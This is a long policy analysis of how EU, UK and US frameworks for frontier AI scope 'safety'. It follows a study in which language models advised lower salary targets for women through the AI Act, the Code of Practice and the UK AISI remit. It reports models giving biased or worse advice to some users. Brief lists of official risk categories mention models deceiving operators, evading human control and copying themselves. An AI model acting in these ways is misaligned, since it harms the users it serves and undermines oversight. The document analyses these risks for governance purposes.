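# What "AI safety" covers in the EU, UK and US frameworks for frontier AI

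## Background: the common starting point and the instruments compared

In government use, "AI safety" means finding out whether an AI model could cause serious harm and acting on the findings. The European Union (EU), the United Kingdom and the United States all do some of this for the most capable models, but they differ on which harms to include. All three consider weapons and hacking. The EU's rules also cover harm to the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, such as non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. The British government has said that its testing institute will not focus on bias or free speech. The US government tests models for dangers to national security and deals with bias separately, mainly as political slant in the models that federal agencies buy.

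Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 80,000 queries to four large language models, which are AI models that write text in reply to a user's request (the "prompt"). Each query described a job candidate and asked what salary to aim for. The researchers changed only the candidate's first name and pronouns, keeping qualifications, experience and occupation constant. All four models recommended higher targets for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. When asked to rank 25 things a candidate might negotiate, the models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men, although no prompt mentioned children or preferences.

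A woman who asks for such advice sees only her own answer, so she is unlikely to notice. Born and colleagues did not observe any negotiations, and they say it would take further evidence to establish whether such advice leads women to earn less.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all did worse when the biography described a less educated person or a non-native speaker of English. Those models are now old. More recently, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 models and found that less fluent prompts got worse answers. The effect of any one aspect of fluency was modest. A one-point improvement on a four-point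 scale raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Different advice is also not always clearly worse. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models recommended lower salaries for non-White users, but also that they more readily advised most non-White groups to see a doctor than White users with the same symptoms.

Suppose a new model gives some groups of users worse advice than others. Under the EU's AI Act, this could be a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that the Act's definition includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights. But a developer could reply that the salary gap also appeared in GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and so is not specific to advanced capabilities. In the UK,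 the same fault lies outside the focus of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body. In the US, the rule that mentions bias requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It is far from obvious that a lower salary figure for women breaches either requirement.

### Frontier models, evaluations and scope

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so models that qualified in 2023 no longer do. EU law uses a wider category, the general-purpose AI model (GPAI model), which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into many products. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of GPAI models that carry systemic risk. Governments single out the most capable models partly because nobody can fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and partly because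 a fault in one widely used model appears in every product that relies on it.

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator chooses a harm, writes tasks that would reveal it, runs them many times and scores the results. The salary study is an evaluation, and so is a hacking test, in which evaluators might give a model flawed software and see whether it can break in. Another common method is red-teaming, where testers act as adversaries and try to provoke bad behaviour.

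Each evaluation tests for particular harms. Running every existing hacking test on a model would not show whether its salary advice changes with the user's name, because no task in those tests varies the name. This is why it matters which harms are in a framework's scope, the set of harms it requires or allows someone to assess as safety issues.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, as Kyrychenko and colleagues describe it, a company that signs must first identify the systemic risks of its model. It then writes a scenario for each risk, evaluates the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with its own acceptance criteria. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on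 these models. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold, withdraw or restrict the model, add safeguards, and repeat the process. If a harm is not identified at the first step, the company does not test for it or report it to the AI Office, and the harm cannot delay the model's release.

### What the governments agreed in 2023

The EU, UK and US started from much the same wording. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, where the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

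The declaration covers social and catastrophic harms in consecutive paragraphs. In the first, the signatories named human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy among the issues that governments need to address, and called all of them "critically important". The second paragraph, which does not mention bias, is about frontier AI. There the signatories described "particular safety risks" from deliberate misuse and from problems of control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, mentioned disinformation as a risk that frontier models might amplify, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

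A government can cite the Bletchley Declaration to support limiting frontier testing to weapons, hacking and control, or to support including rights, since the signatories began by affirming that AI should be safe "in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The declaration also allowed each country to classify risks according to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and the EU, UK and US have more or less done so.

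Two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden signed executive order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order was addressed to federal agencies and set out eight principles. The first was that AI must be safe and secure, the fourth concerned equity and civil rights, and the sixth concerned privacy and civil liberties. The order also connected safety to discrimination in its definition of red-teaming, which gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws that testers look for. A tester using that definition could have reported the salary gap as an ordinary finding.

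Even here the most dangerous models had a narrower definition of their own. The order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large, broadly applicable model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. It gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
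- enabling powerful cyber attacks
- evading human control through deception.

Biden's executive order made civil rights part of AI policy as a whole and part of how AI is tested, but it did not include discrimination among the things that make a model dangerous.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. In another order, which the Federal Register (2025) printed at the end of that month, Trump told senior advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the revoked order.

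### The break in Paris

The split became public at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, when the EU signed the closing statement but Britain and the United States did not. The statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of 60 signatories, commits them to AI that is "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". It refers to gender equality, linguistic diversity, digital divides and the environment. It praises the Bletchley summit but does not mention weapons or losing control of a model.

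The UK and US appear to have had different reasons for refusing to sign. A British government spokesperson told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that the government agreed with much of the text, but that it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The text supports the second criticism. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government actually disagreed with. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw a British strategy of aligning with Trump. Downing Street denied this and said the decision was about Britain's national interest.

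The US government gave no formal reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal newspaper. *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, mentions reported American irritation at the weight placed on multilateralism and at the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That account is second-hand, and the best evidence of what the administration thought is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit.

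Vance began by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety but about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and criticised two EU laws, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the GDPR on personal data. He argued that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would serve the public or the companies. In his best-known line, he said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He qualified this near the end, saying that not all safety concerns "go out the window", "but focus matters".

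Vance, like Biden, thought biased models were a problem for government, but he meant something different by bias and would have tested for it differently. Biden's order used the word alongside discrimination, the unequal treatment of groups of people. In his speech, Vance talked about *ideological* bias, and his example was an image generator that had shown George Washington as black. He promised that American AI would be free of such bias and would never restrict citizens' right to free speech.

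CSIS's commentary describes a Paris summit at which nearly every leader preferred to talk about growth, so it would be too simple to say that Europe defended safety there while the United States and Britain abandoned it. President Emmanuel Macron, the host, presented a European model built on intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, and did not emphasise fundamental rights. Joint declarations also continued after Paris. The United States, Britain and the EU all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at the next summit in February 2026, as ThePrint (2026) reported. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration, so endorsing it required little of them.

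### Instruments of different kinds

Since the Paris summit, the three positions have had to be inferred from each government's own rules and institutions, which differ. The American testing body, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

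| Instrument | What it is | Whom it directs | If a harm is missing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | A statute | Developers that place models on the EU market | The Act gives them no duty to assess that harm |
| EU: the Code | A voluntary code under the statute | Companies that sign | Signatories owe nothing on it under the Code, but the Act still applies |
| UK: AISI's remit | The priorities of a research body | The institute's own staff | The institute does not study it; the law stays as it was |
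| US: CAISI's testing | Government tests under voluntary agreements | CAISI and the developers that agree | The testers do not look for it |
| US: purchasing rule | A condition on federal contracts | Agencies, and companies that sell to them | It has no bearing on the sale under this rule |

The three instruments can't be compared simply as lists of harms, because the effect of omitting a harm differs between them. When the EU leaves a harm out of its statute, developers have one fewer legal duty, whereas an omission by AISI changes only what a few teams of researchers work on. Discrimination by a British employer, for example, remains as illegal as before. An omission therefore proves neither that a government ignores the harm nor that someone else is dealing with it. When the British government dropped bias from AISI's focus, Meyer asked who would now monitor it and had received no answer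 by the time of publication.

A risk's inclusion in a list can also mislead readers about what developers must assess. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, but they are not among the four risks that every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must assess. One of the American lists is not open to inspection. It belongs to a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that the White House completed in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the framework as a test of hacking capabilities, which would make its scope very narrow. Outsiders could not check this description, because the White House had still not published the text when CBS News reported on it the following month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

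## The European Union: fundamental rights within systemic risk

Article 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets one protective aim that covers health, safety and the fundamental rights in the Charter, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The EU argues from this aim that a model that damages people's rights on a large scale is dangerous, just as a model that damages their health is, so its developer should look for both kinds of harm before releasing it.

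Lawmakers kept this aim when they loosened other parts of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) amends the Act to ease several duties for companies, but it describes bias detection and correction as "a substantial public interest" because they protect people from discrimination. To test whether a model treats ethnic or religious groups differently, a developer may need data on people's ethnicity or religion, which EU data protection law normally forbids companies to process. The amendment lets developers of AI models in general use such data to find and correct bias, but only exceptionally and under strict safeguards.

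The same law bans AI systems made to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such images because the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The lawmakers' stated reasons include lasting psychological harm to victims and harm to their "human dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life", without classifying the problem as one of safety or rights.

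Employers and makers of recruitment software are closer to the person affected by discrimination than the developer of a general-purpose model is. One reason to ask the developer to deal with it anyway is that every product built on a model may inherit its faults, and a recruitment firm that rents access to the model usually can't retrain it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that developers can address some risks more reliably in the model than every product maker can separately. Their examples are leaking sensitive training data and generating prohibited content, but the reasoning seems to apply to bias as well.

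It applies less well where the harm depends on how someone uses the answer. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that product makers and their customers understand the setting in which a model is used better than its developer does. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the Act counts as a systemic risk

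Two definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* determine which harms the developers of the most advanced models must assess. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as models improve.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long sentence with four parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
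- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- The impact comes either from how widely the models reach or from harm, actual or "reasonably foreseeable", to any of five things: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
- The risk can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the developer through the companies that build on the model to the people who use their products.

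The Act's definition of systemic risk lists safety and fundamental rights as separate items. The Code later covered all systemic risks in a chapter titled "Safety and Security", and it calls most measures against these risks "safety mitigations". Biased salary advice can therefore count as a safety matter in the EU's vocabulary.

An effect on rights also counts only if it causes a significant impact on the EU market. This wording suits a law whose first purpose is to improve the functioning of that market, but it excludes a great deal. A single unfair answer is not a systemic risk, however badly it affects the person who receives it. Foreseeable effects count as well as actual ones, though, so a risk can qualify before anyone is harmed.

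The phrase "specific to" is the hardest to interpret. On a narrow reading, a risk qualifies only if it arises with the most advanced models and not with weaker ones. On a broader reading, a risk also qualifies if advanced capabilities make it much worse. The narrow reading would exclude most bias, since old and small models are biased too. It might also exclude some hacking risks, because weaker models can already help an attacker to some degree. The broader reading avoids these exclusions but makes the phrase less restrictive.

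Recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, gives some support to the broader reading. It says systemic risks should be understood "to increase with model capabilities and model reach", so they presumably exist in a smaller form at lower capability. The recital also names "model fairness" among the factors that influence systemic risk, and gives the spread of discriminatory content as an example. Its list of risks identified by "international approaches" includes harmful bias and discrimination, along with CBRN weapons, hacking, problems of control and models that copy themselves.

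A recital helps readers interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. The European Commission's guidelines on these models do not settle the question either. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from attack and theft. Article 55 doesn't list harms, so a developer who wants to know whether to test for discrimination has to go back to the definition of systemic risk.

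### How a signatory of the Code identifies risks

Lawmakers left much of the sorting of risks to others. According to the European Commission's *Recital 116*, codes of practice should help to establish a taxonomy of systemic risks. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the result for the most advanced models. Under Measure 2.1 of their chapter, a company that has signed the Code does the following:

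1. It compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It starts from five types of risk, one for each of the five things named in the Act's definition, including fundamental rights.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks of this model.
4. It adds the four specified systemic risks, whatever it decided about the others. These are CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

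The company cannot compile the list from its own imagination alone. It must take into account research and other information about AI models in general, what it knows about its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office. It must also draw on a set of examples in Appendix 1.1, which is much wider than the four specified risks:

- major accidents, and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure
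- risks to public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare and economic security
- risks to freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy and personal data
- risks to democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

A company that never considered discrimination would therefore not have followed the Code. Considering a risk is only the first step. Appendix 1.2.1 lists three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, taken from the Act's definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can have that impact spread at scale across the value chain.

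Six further characteristics are useful but not essential to the analysis. A risk looks more systemic if it grows with the model's capabilities or its reach, develops quickly, can set off other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm. Several of these fit an engineered virus or a cyber attack closely. Unequal treatment tends to be slow and spread over many small decisions, so it fits mainly through its reach and perhaps the difficulty of reversing it.

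Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, several of which concern rights. The capabilities it lists include those that "could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The model tendencies include "discriminatory bias", disregard for fundamental rights, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's legally protected interests. The appendix also lists features of the setting, such as the number of users and a lack of explainability.

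A source of systemic risk is only something that might give rise to such a risk. A company that finds discriminatory bias in its model has reason to examine the risk of discrimination more closely, but it may still conclude that the risk is not systemic. The drafters also mention exploitation based on protected characteristics in the definition of harmful manipulation. A company must assess the risk of harmful manipulation in any case, but manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do, so ordinary biased advice would rarely qualify.

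### Biased salary advice, followed through the steps

Suppose a signatory is about to release a new model, which will run in the signatory's own chat app and in recruitment software across the EU. The model suggests lower salaries for women than for men with the same qualifications, as all four models did in the study by Born and colleagues.

The risk should easily make the first list. Non-discrimination is among the examples the company must draw on, and the company would find the salary study through a literature review, one of the research methods the Code suggests. It would then probably identify discriminatory bias as the source of the risk and the number of users as a factor that increases the harm. Next it has to decide whether the risk has the three essential characteristics.

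| Essential characteristic | Reason to keep the risk | Reason to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | People may trust a more capable model with more of a hiring decision | The same gap appeared in GPT-5.4-mini, a small model |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Pay matters to the labour market, and foreseeable effects count | Born and colleagues did not observe negotiations, so the effect on actual pay is unknown |
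| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Many products may pass on the same advice | Product makers may be able to correct it with their own instructions and checks |

All three characteristics are essential, so the company can drop the risk if it has a good argument that one is missing. Its best argument is about capabilities, because the bias is plainly not confined to the most advanced models. The argument about market impact is weaker than it looks, because a lack of evidence on actual pay does not make an effect unforeseeable. The drafters recognised the precautionary principle for risks with poor data, and they asked companies to consider current adoption rates and project them forward.

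The company could test its argument about capabilities by running the same queries on several generations of its own models. If newer models showed a wider gap, it would be hard to maintain that capability had nothing to do with the risk. In the published figures, the gap was about ten times as wide with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as with the older Llama 3.3 70B, but this is weak evidence about capability because the models come from different companies and their training differed in many other ways.

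Developers must assess the four specified risks even if they believe their model doesn't add to them. For example, a developer who believes that its model adds nothing to what hackers can already do must still assess cyber offence, and can then report that belief as the result. For discrimination, a developer can conclude that its model adds no risk before running a full evaluation. Participants in the drafting disagreed about whether fundamental rights should have this weaker position.

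If the company dropped the salary gap, the AI Office could still find out. Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which must describe how it identified risks belonging to the five types. An official could read it and ask why discrimination was not among the results. But the Code does not expressly require a separate explanation for each risk that a company rejects, so a brief description might reveal very little.

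### What follows if the risk stays in

If the company decides the risk is systemic, it must treat that risk about as seriously as the risk of a cyber attack. Under Measure 2.2, it writes one or more scenarios. One might be that a recruitment platform uses the model to propose opening pay offers, the model proposes lower offers for women, and employers accept most of the proposals without checking.

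The company then evaluates the model. It could repeat the published study, changing only names and pronouns, but Samwald and colleagues also require open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The evaluators might try whole CVs instead of short descriptions, or write in Polish and Portuguese. They might also let the model carry out several steps of a hiring process, in case small differences add up. The company uses the results to estimate how probable and severe the harm would be. Samwald and colleagues do not require a numerical estimate, and they give "moderate" and "critical" as examples of acceptable scores.

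Measure 4.1 leaves it to the company, in the first instance, to decide how much bias is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. This works for hacking, where a tier might be the ability to break into a certain kind of network without help. It fits bias poorly, because bias is mainly a tendency and may not increase in steps. For risks outside the specified four, such as bias, the company may therefore choose other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It might decide that the average salary recommendation for women may differ by no more than 1% from that for otherwise identical men.

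The company would choose that 1% itself, because the Code sets no maximum for bias or any other risk. The company must justify its choice to the AI Office and leave a safety margin, since its tests may have missed something and its safeguards may fail.

If the model exceeds the limit, the company may not simply go ahead. It could retrain the model on better examples, filter its answers, or give recruitment firms a tool for checking their own products. It then has to repeat the assessment. Measure 4.2 also allows the company to restrict the model's use, which would be far cheaper than withdrawing the model. A company might therefore well forbid customers to use the model for setting pay and then argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. That argument would not cover a woman who asks the chat app for advice on her own salary.

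The Model Report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. It must contain the relevant evaluation results, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. For its most capable models, a company normally updates the report at least every six months. Signatories publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

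A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one for a particular risk if it foresees no materially different scenario, finds no worse scores on suitable light benchmarks, and knows of no other reason for concern. It can then give outside evaluators less access. The earlier model must be an acceptable point of comparison. If the company released it before the chapter's publication in July 2025, it need not have gone through the Code's full assessment, but there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could try to use this rule to carry an old bias forward by arguing that the new model is no worse, but published evidence of the bias would count against that argument.

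### Rights and the reporting of serious incidents

Signatories must report serious incidents in which their model was directly or indirectly involved, even if they did not identify the type of harm as a systemic risk before release. Article 3(49) of the Act defines serious incidents to include infringements of duties under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights", along with deaths, damage to health and disruption of critical infrastructure.

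The deadlines in Measure 9.3 give an idea of how urgent the drafters considered each kind of harm. They run from the day the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
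| A death | 10 days |
| An infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

If a court found that an employer had broken EU equality law by following the model's salary suggestions, the developer would have to report the model's role within 15 days of learning of it. The developer would also have to consider the incident when it next compiled its list of risks, and might have to update its Model Report before then. An actual case of unlawful discrimination would make it harder to leave that risk off the list again.

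This works only if somebody notices the incident. A death or a power cut is usually obvious, but people who receive biased advice are unlikely to notice the bias. Companies must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases. That would help, but these sources would not contain a case that nobody had discovered.

### What signing the Code does in law

The Code creates no new legal duties, and a company may decline to sign it or withdraw later. The company would still have to comply with Article 55, so only the method of compliance is voluntary. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found that the EU is the only one of the twenty to place a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

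Legal scholars disagree about how much protection a signatory gets in return. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code gives a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. The Commission would then have to treat a signatory as compliant unless it could show otherwise. Other scholars regard the Code as only a way to present evidence of compliance.

The text of the Act supports the second view. Article 55(2) lets developers rely on codes "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is available (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). It reserves the presumption of conformity for those standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Samwald and colleagues also state in the chapter's objectives that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

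The company with the biased model might follow every step, conclude in good faith that the salary gap was not specific to advanced capabilities, and release the model. The Commission could still decide that the gap was a systemic risk and that the company had broken Article 55 by failing to assess it. A presumption of conformity would have made that decision harder to reach.

Signing the Code has practical advantages. In its *General FAQ* on the Code, the European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that does not sign may therefore have to explain how its approach to discrimination differs from the Code's, which it rejected.

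### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. New names may take time to appear on the list. Fewer companies go through the process described above, because the safety chapter is relevant only to the few that develop the most advanced models. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models.

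xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must demonstrate by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter is the one that covers fundamental rights. As a signatory, xAI must consider non-discrimination and hateful content when it compiles its list of risks, as must Anthropic and OpenAI.

Meta is not on the list. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, objecting to legal uncertainty and to measures that it said went beyond the Act. If it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, the Act's definition of systemic risk still applies to it, including the reference to fundamental rights. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

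### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from a British association for technology law, enforcement begins in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for models already on the market. A developer therefore has an extra year before the AI Office can act on bias in an older model.

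The AI Office can now demand information, require access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these powers as something to use when discussion is not enough. Officials still prefer the "technical compliance dialogue", in which the AI Office and a developer discuss how the developer assesses and reduces risks. They held such dialogues throughout the first year and expected to continue or intensify them.

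Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, gave misleading information or refused access to a model. It must hear the developer first, and must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

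The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Its safety unit of about 36 to 40 people has to monitor weapons, hacking and loss of control, as well as any risks to rights that companies identify. With so few staff, the AI Office will rely heavily on what developers choose to put in their reports. Politics may also limit what it does. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Leicht criticises attempts to regulate frontier models from outside the countries that build them.

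Still, the AI Office has the powers to pursue the salary gap. It could ask the developer why discrimination was missing from its list of systemic risks, obtain access to the model and run the changed-name test itself. If it found the same gap, it could require the developer to correct it. If fined, the developer could challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The judges might then have to decide whether a bias that small models share can be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

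## The United Kingdom: from AI safety to AI security

No British official has powers over frontier models comparable to those of the EU's AI Office. The government relies on AISI, which tests models when their developers agree to share them. When ministers opened the institute in November 2023, they wanted it to test for bias, among many other things. Fifteen months later the government renamed it and dropped bias from its focus.

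### The remit of 2023

At the launch of the AI Safety Institute, ministers promised that it would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).

The institute then belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas that the first evaluations would probably cover:

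- dual-use capabilities, such as helping someone to commit cyber crime, acquire weapons or run a disinformation campaign
- societal impacts, including privacy harms, psychological effects, manipulation, damage to democracy, "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination"
- the strength of a model's safeguards against people who try to break them
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

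A test of whether salary advice changes with the user's name would have belonged in the second area. It would also have met DSIT's definition of AI safety, which covered physical, psychological, social and economic harms at any scale, from one person to the whole world. This definition is broader than the EU's definition of systemic risk.

In 2023, DSIT defined "AI security" separately, as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. When ministers used the word "security" in 2025, they meant protecting the country from people who use AI for weapons, hacking or crime, so the 2023 definition is a poor guide to what the institute's present name means.

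DSIT always expected organisations outside the institute to do some of the work on bias. It expected some evaluations of societal impacts to take place after a model's release, and wanted them to build on research elsewhere, including at the Ada Lovelace Institute.

### What changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications" and rules out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee.

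| Subject | Remit of November 2023 | Position in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | In | In |
| Cyber attacks | In | In |
| Loss of control | In | Not in the press release, but in Kyle's letter |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cyber crime in general | In, with a new team |
| Manipulation and damage to democracy | In | No specific plan, though Kyle spoke of protecting "democratic values" |
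| Privacy and psychological harm | In | No mention |
| Bias and discrimination | In | Outside the focus |
| Freedom of speech | No mention | Outside the focus |

Freedom of speech, in the last row, was not on DSIT's list in 2023, so ministers were ruling out something the institute had no stated plan to study. Vance had talked about ideological bias and free speech together in Paris that week. The British wording may have been meant partly for the US government, though Kyle did not give this as a reason.

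The institute appears to have kept loss of control in its remit, although the press release alone might have suggested otherwise. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (2025), a Press Association report, named "the risk of AI becoming autonomous" as part of the existing remit, alongside crime and security. Kyle's letter made this clearer. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Kyle wrote that risks might come not only from people misusing models "but from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them.

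The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess what advanced models can do in dual-use science, meaning research with both peaceful and weapons uses. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". (Anyone can download an open model, while the developer of a closed one keeps control of it.) Some of this dated from 2023, when DSIT had put open models within the institute's scope and planned to use defence specialists' expertise.

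Kyle said that the institute "will not focus on" bias. This wording does not forbid research on the subject, but it is unlikely to encourage it.

### The case for a narrower remit

The best argument for Kyle's decision comes from the institute's founding plan, in which DSIT wrote in 2023 that only governments could run national security evaluations, because the evaluators need very sensitive knowledge. An evaluator judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous has to know which advice would work, and can't safely publish the answers. By contrast, Born and colleagues needed only ordinary queries to find the salary gap. DSIT also wanted the institute to concentrate on research that others could not or would not do, and Kyle can be read as applying that rule more strictly.

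The institute's small staff was another reason to put weapons risks first. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported having about two dozen researchers in February 2024. A team of that size can't test each new model for everything, and missing a weapons risk could kill people. This argument has lost some of its force as the institute has grown. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that it had more than 100 technical specialists.

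Supporters of the change can also point out that others are responsible for dealing with bias. The Equality Act already prohibits discrimination, and Britain has a data regulator. In the letter, though, Kyle relied on two programmes in the department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the work on AI assurance, as Kyle described it, makes sure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

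Neither programme, as Kyle described it, involves testing frontier models before release. AISI can do that, whereas academics usually have to wait until a model is on sale, when other companies may already have built products on it. Testing for bias by sending a model the same few thousand questions with different names also costs little compared with a serious biology evaluation. The division of labour is therefore a good reason for AISI to spend little on bias, but it doesn't justify spending nothing.

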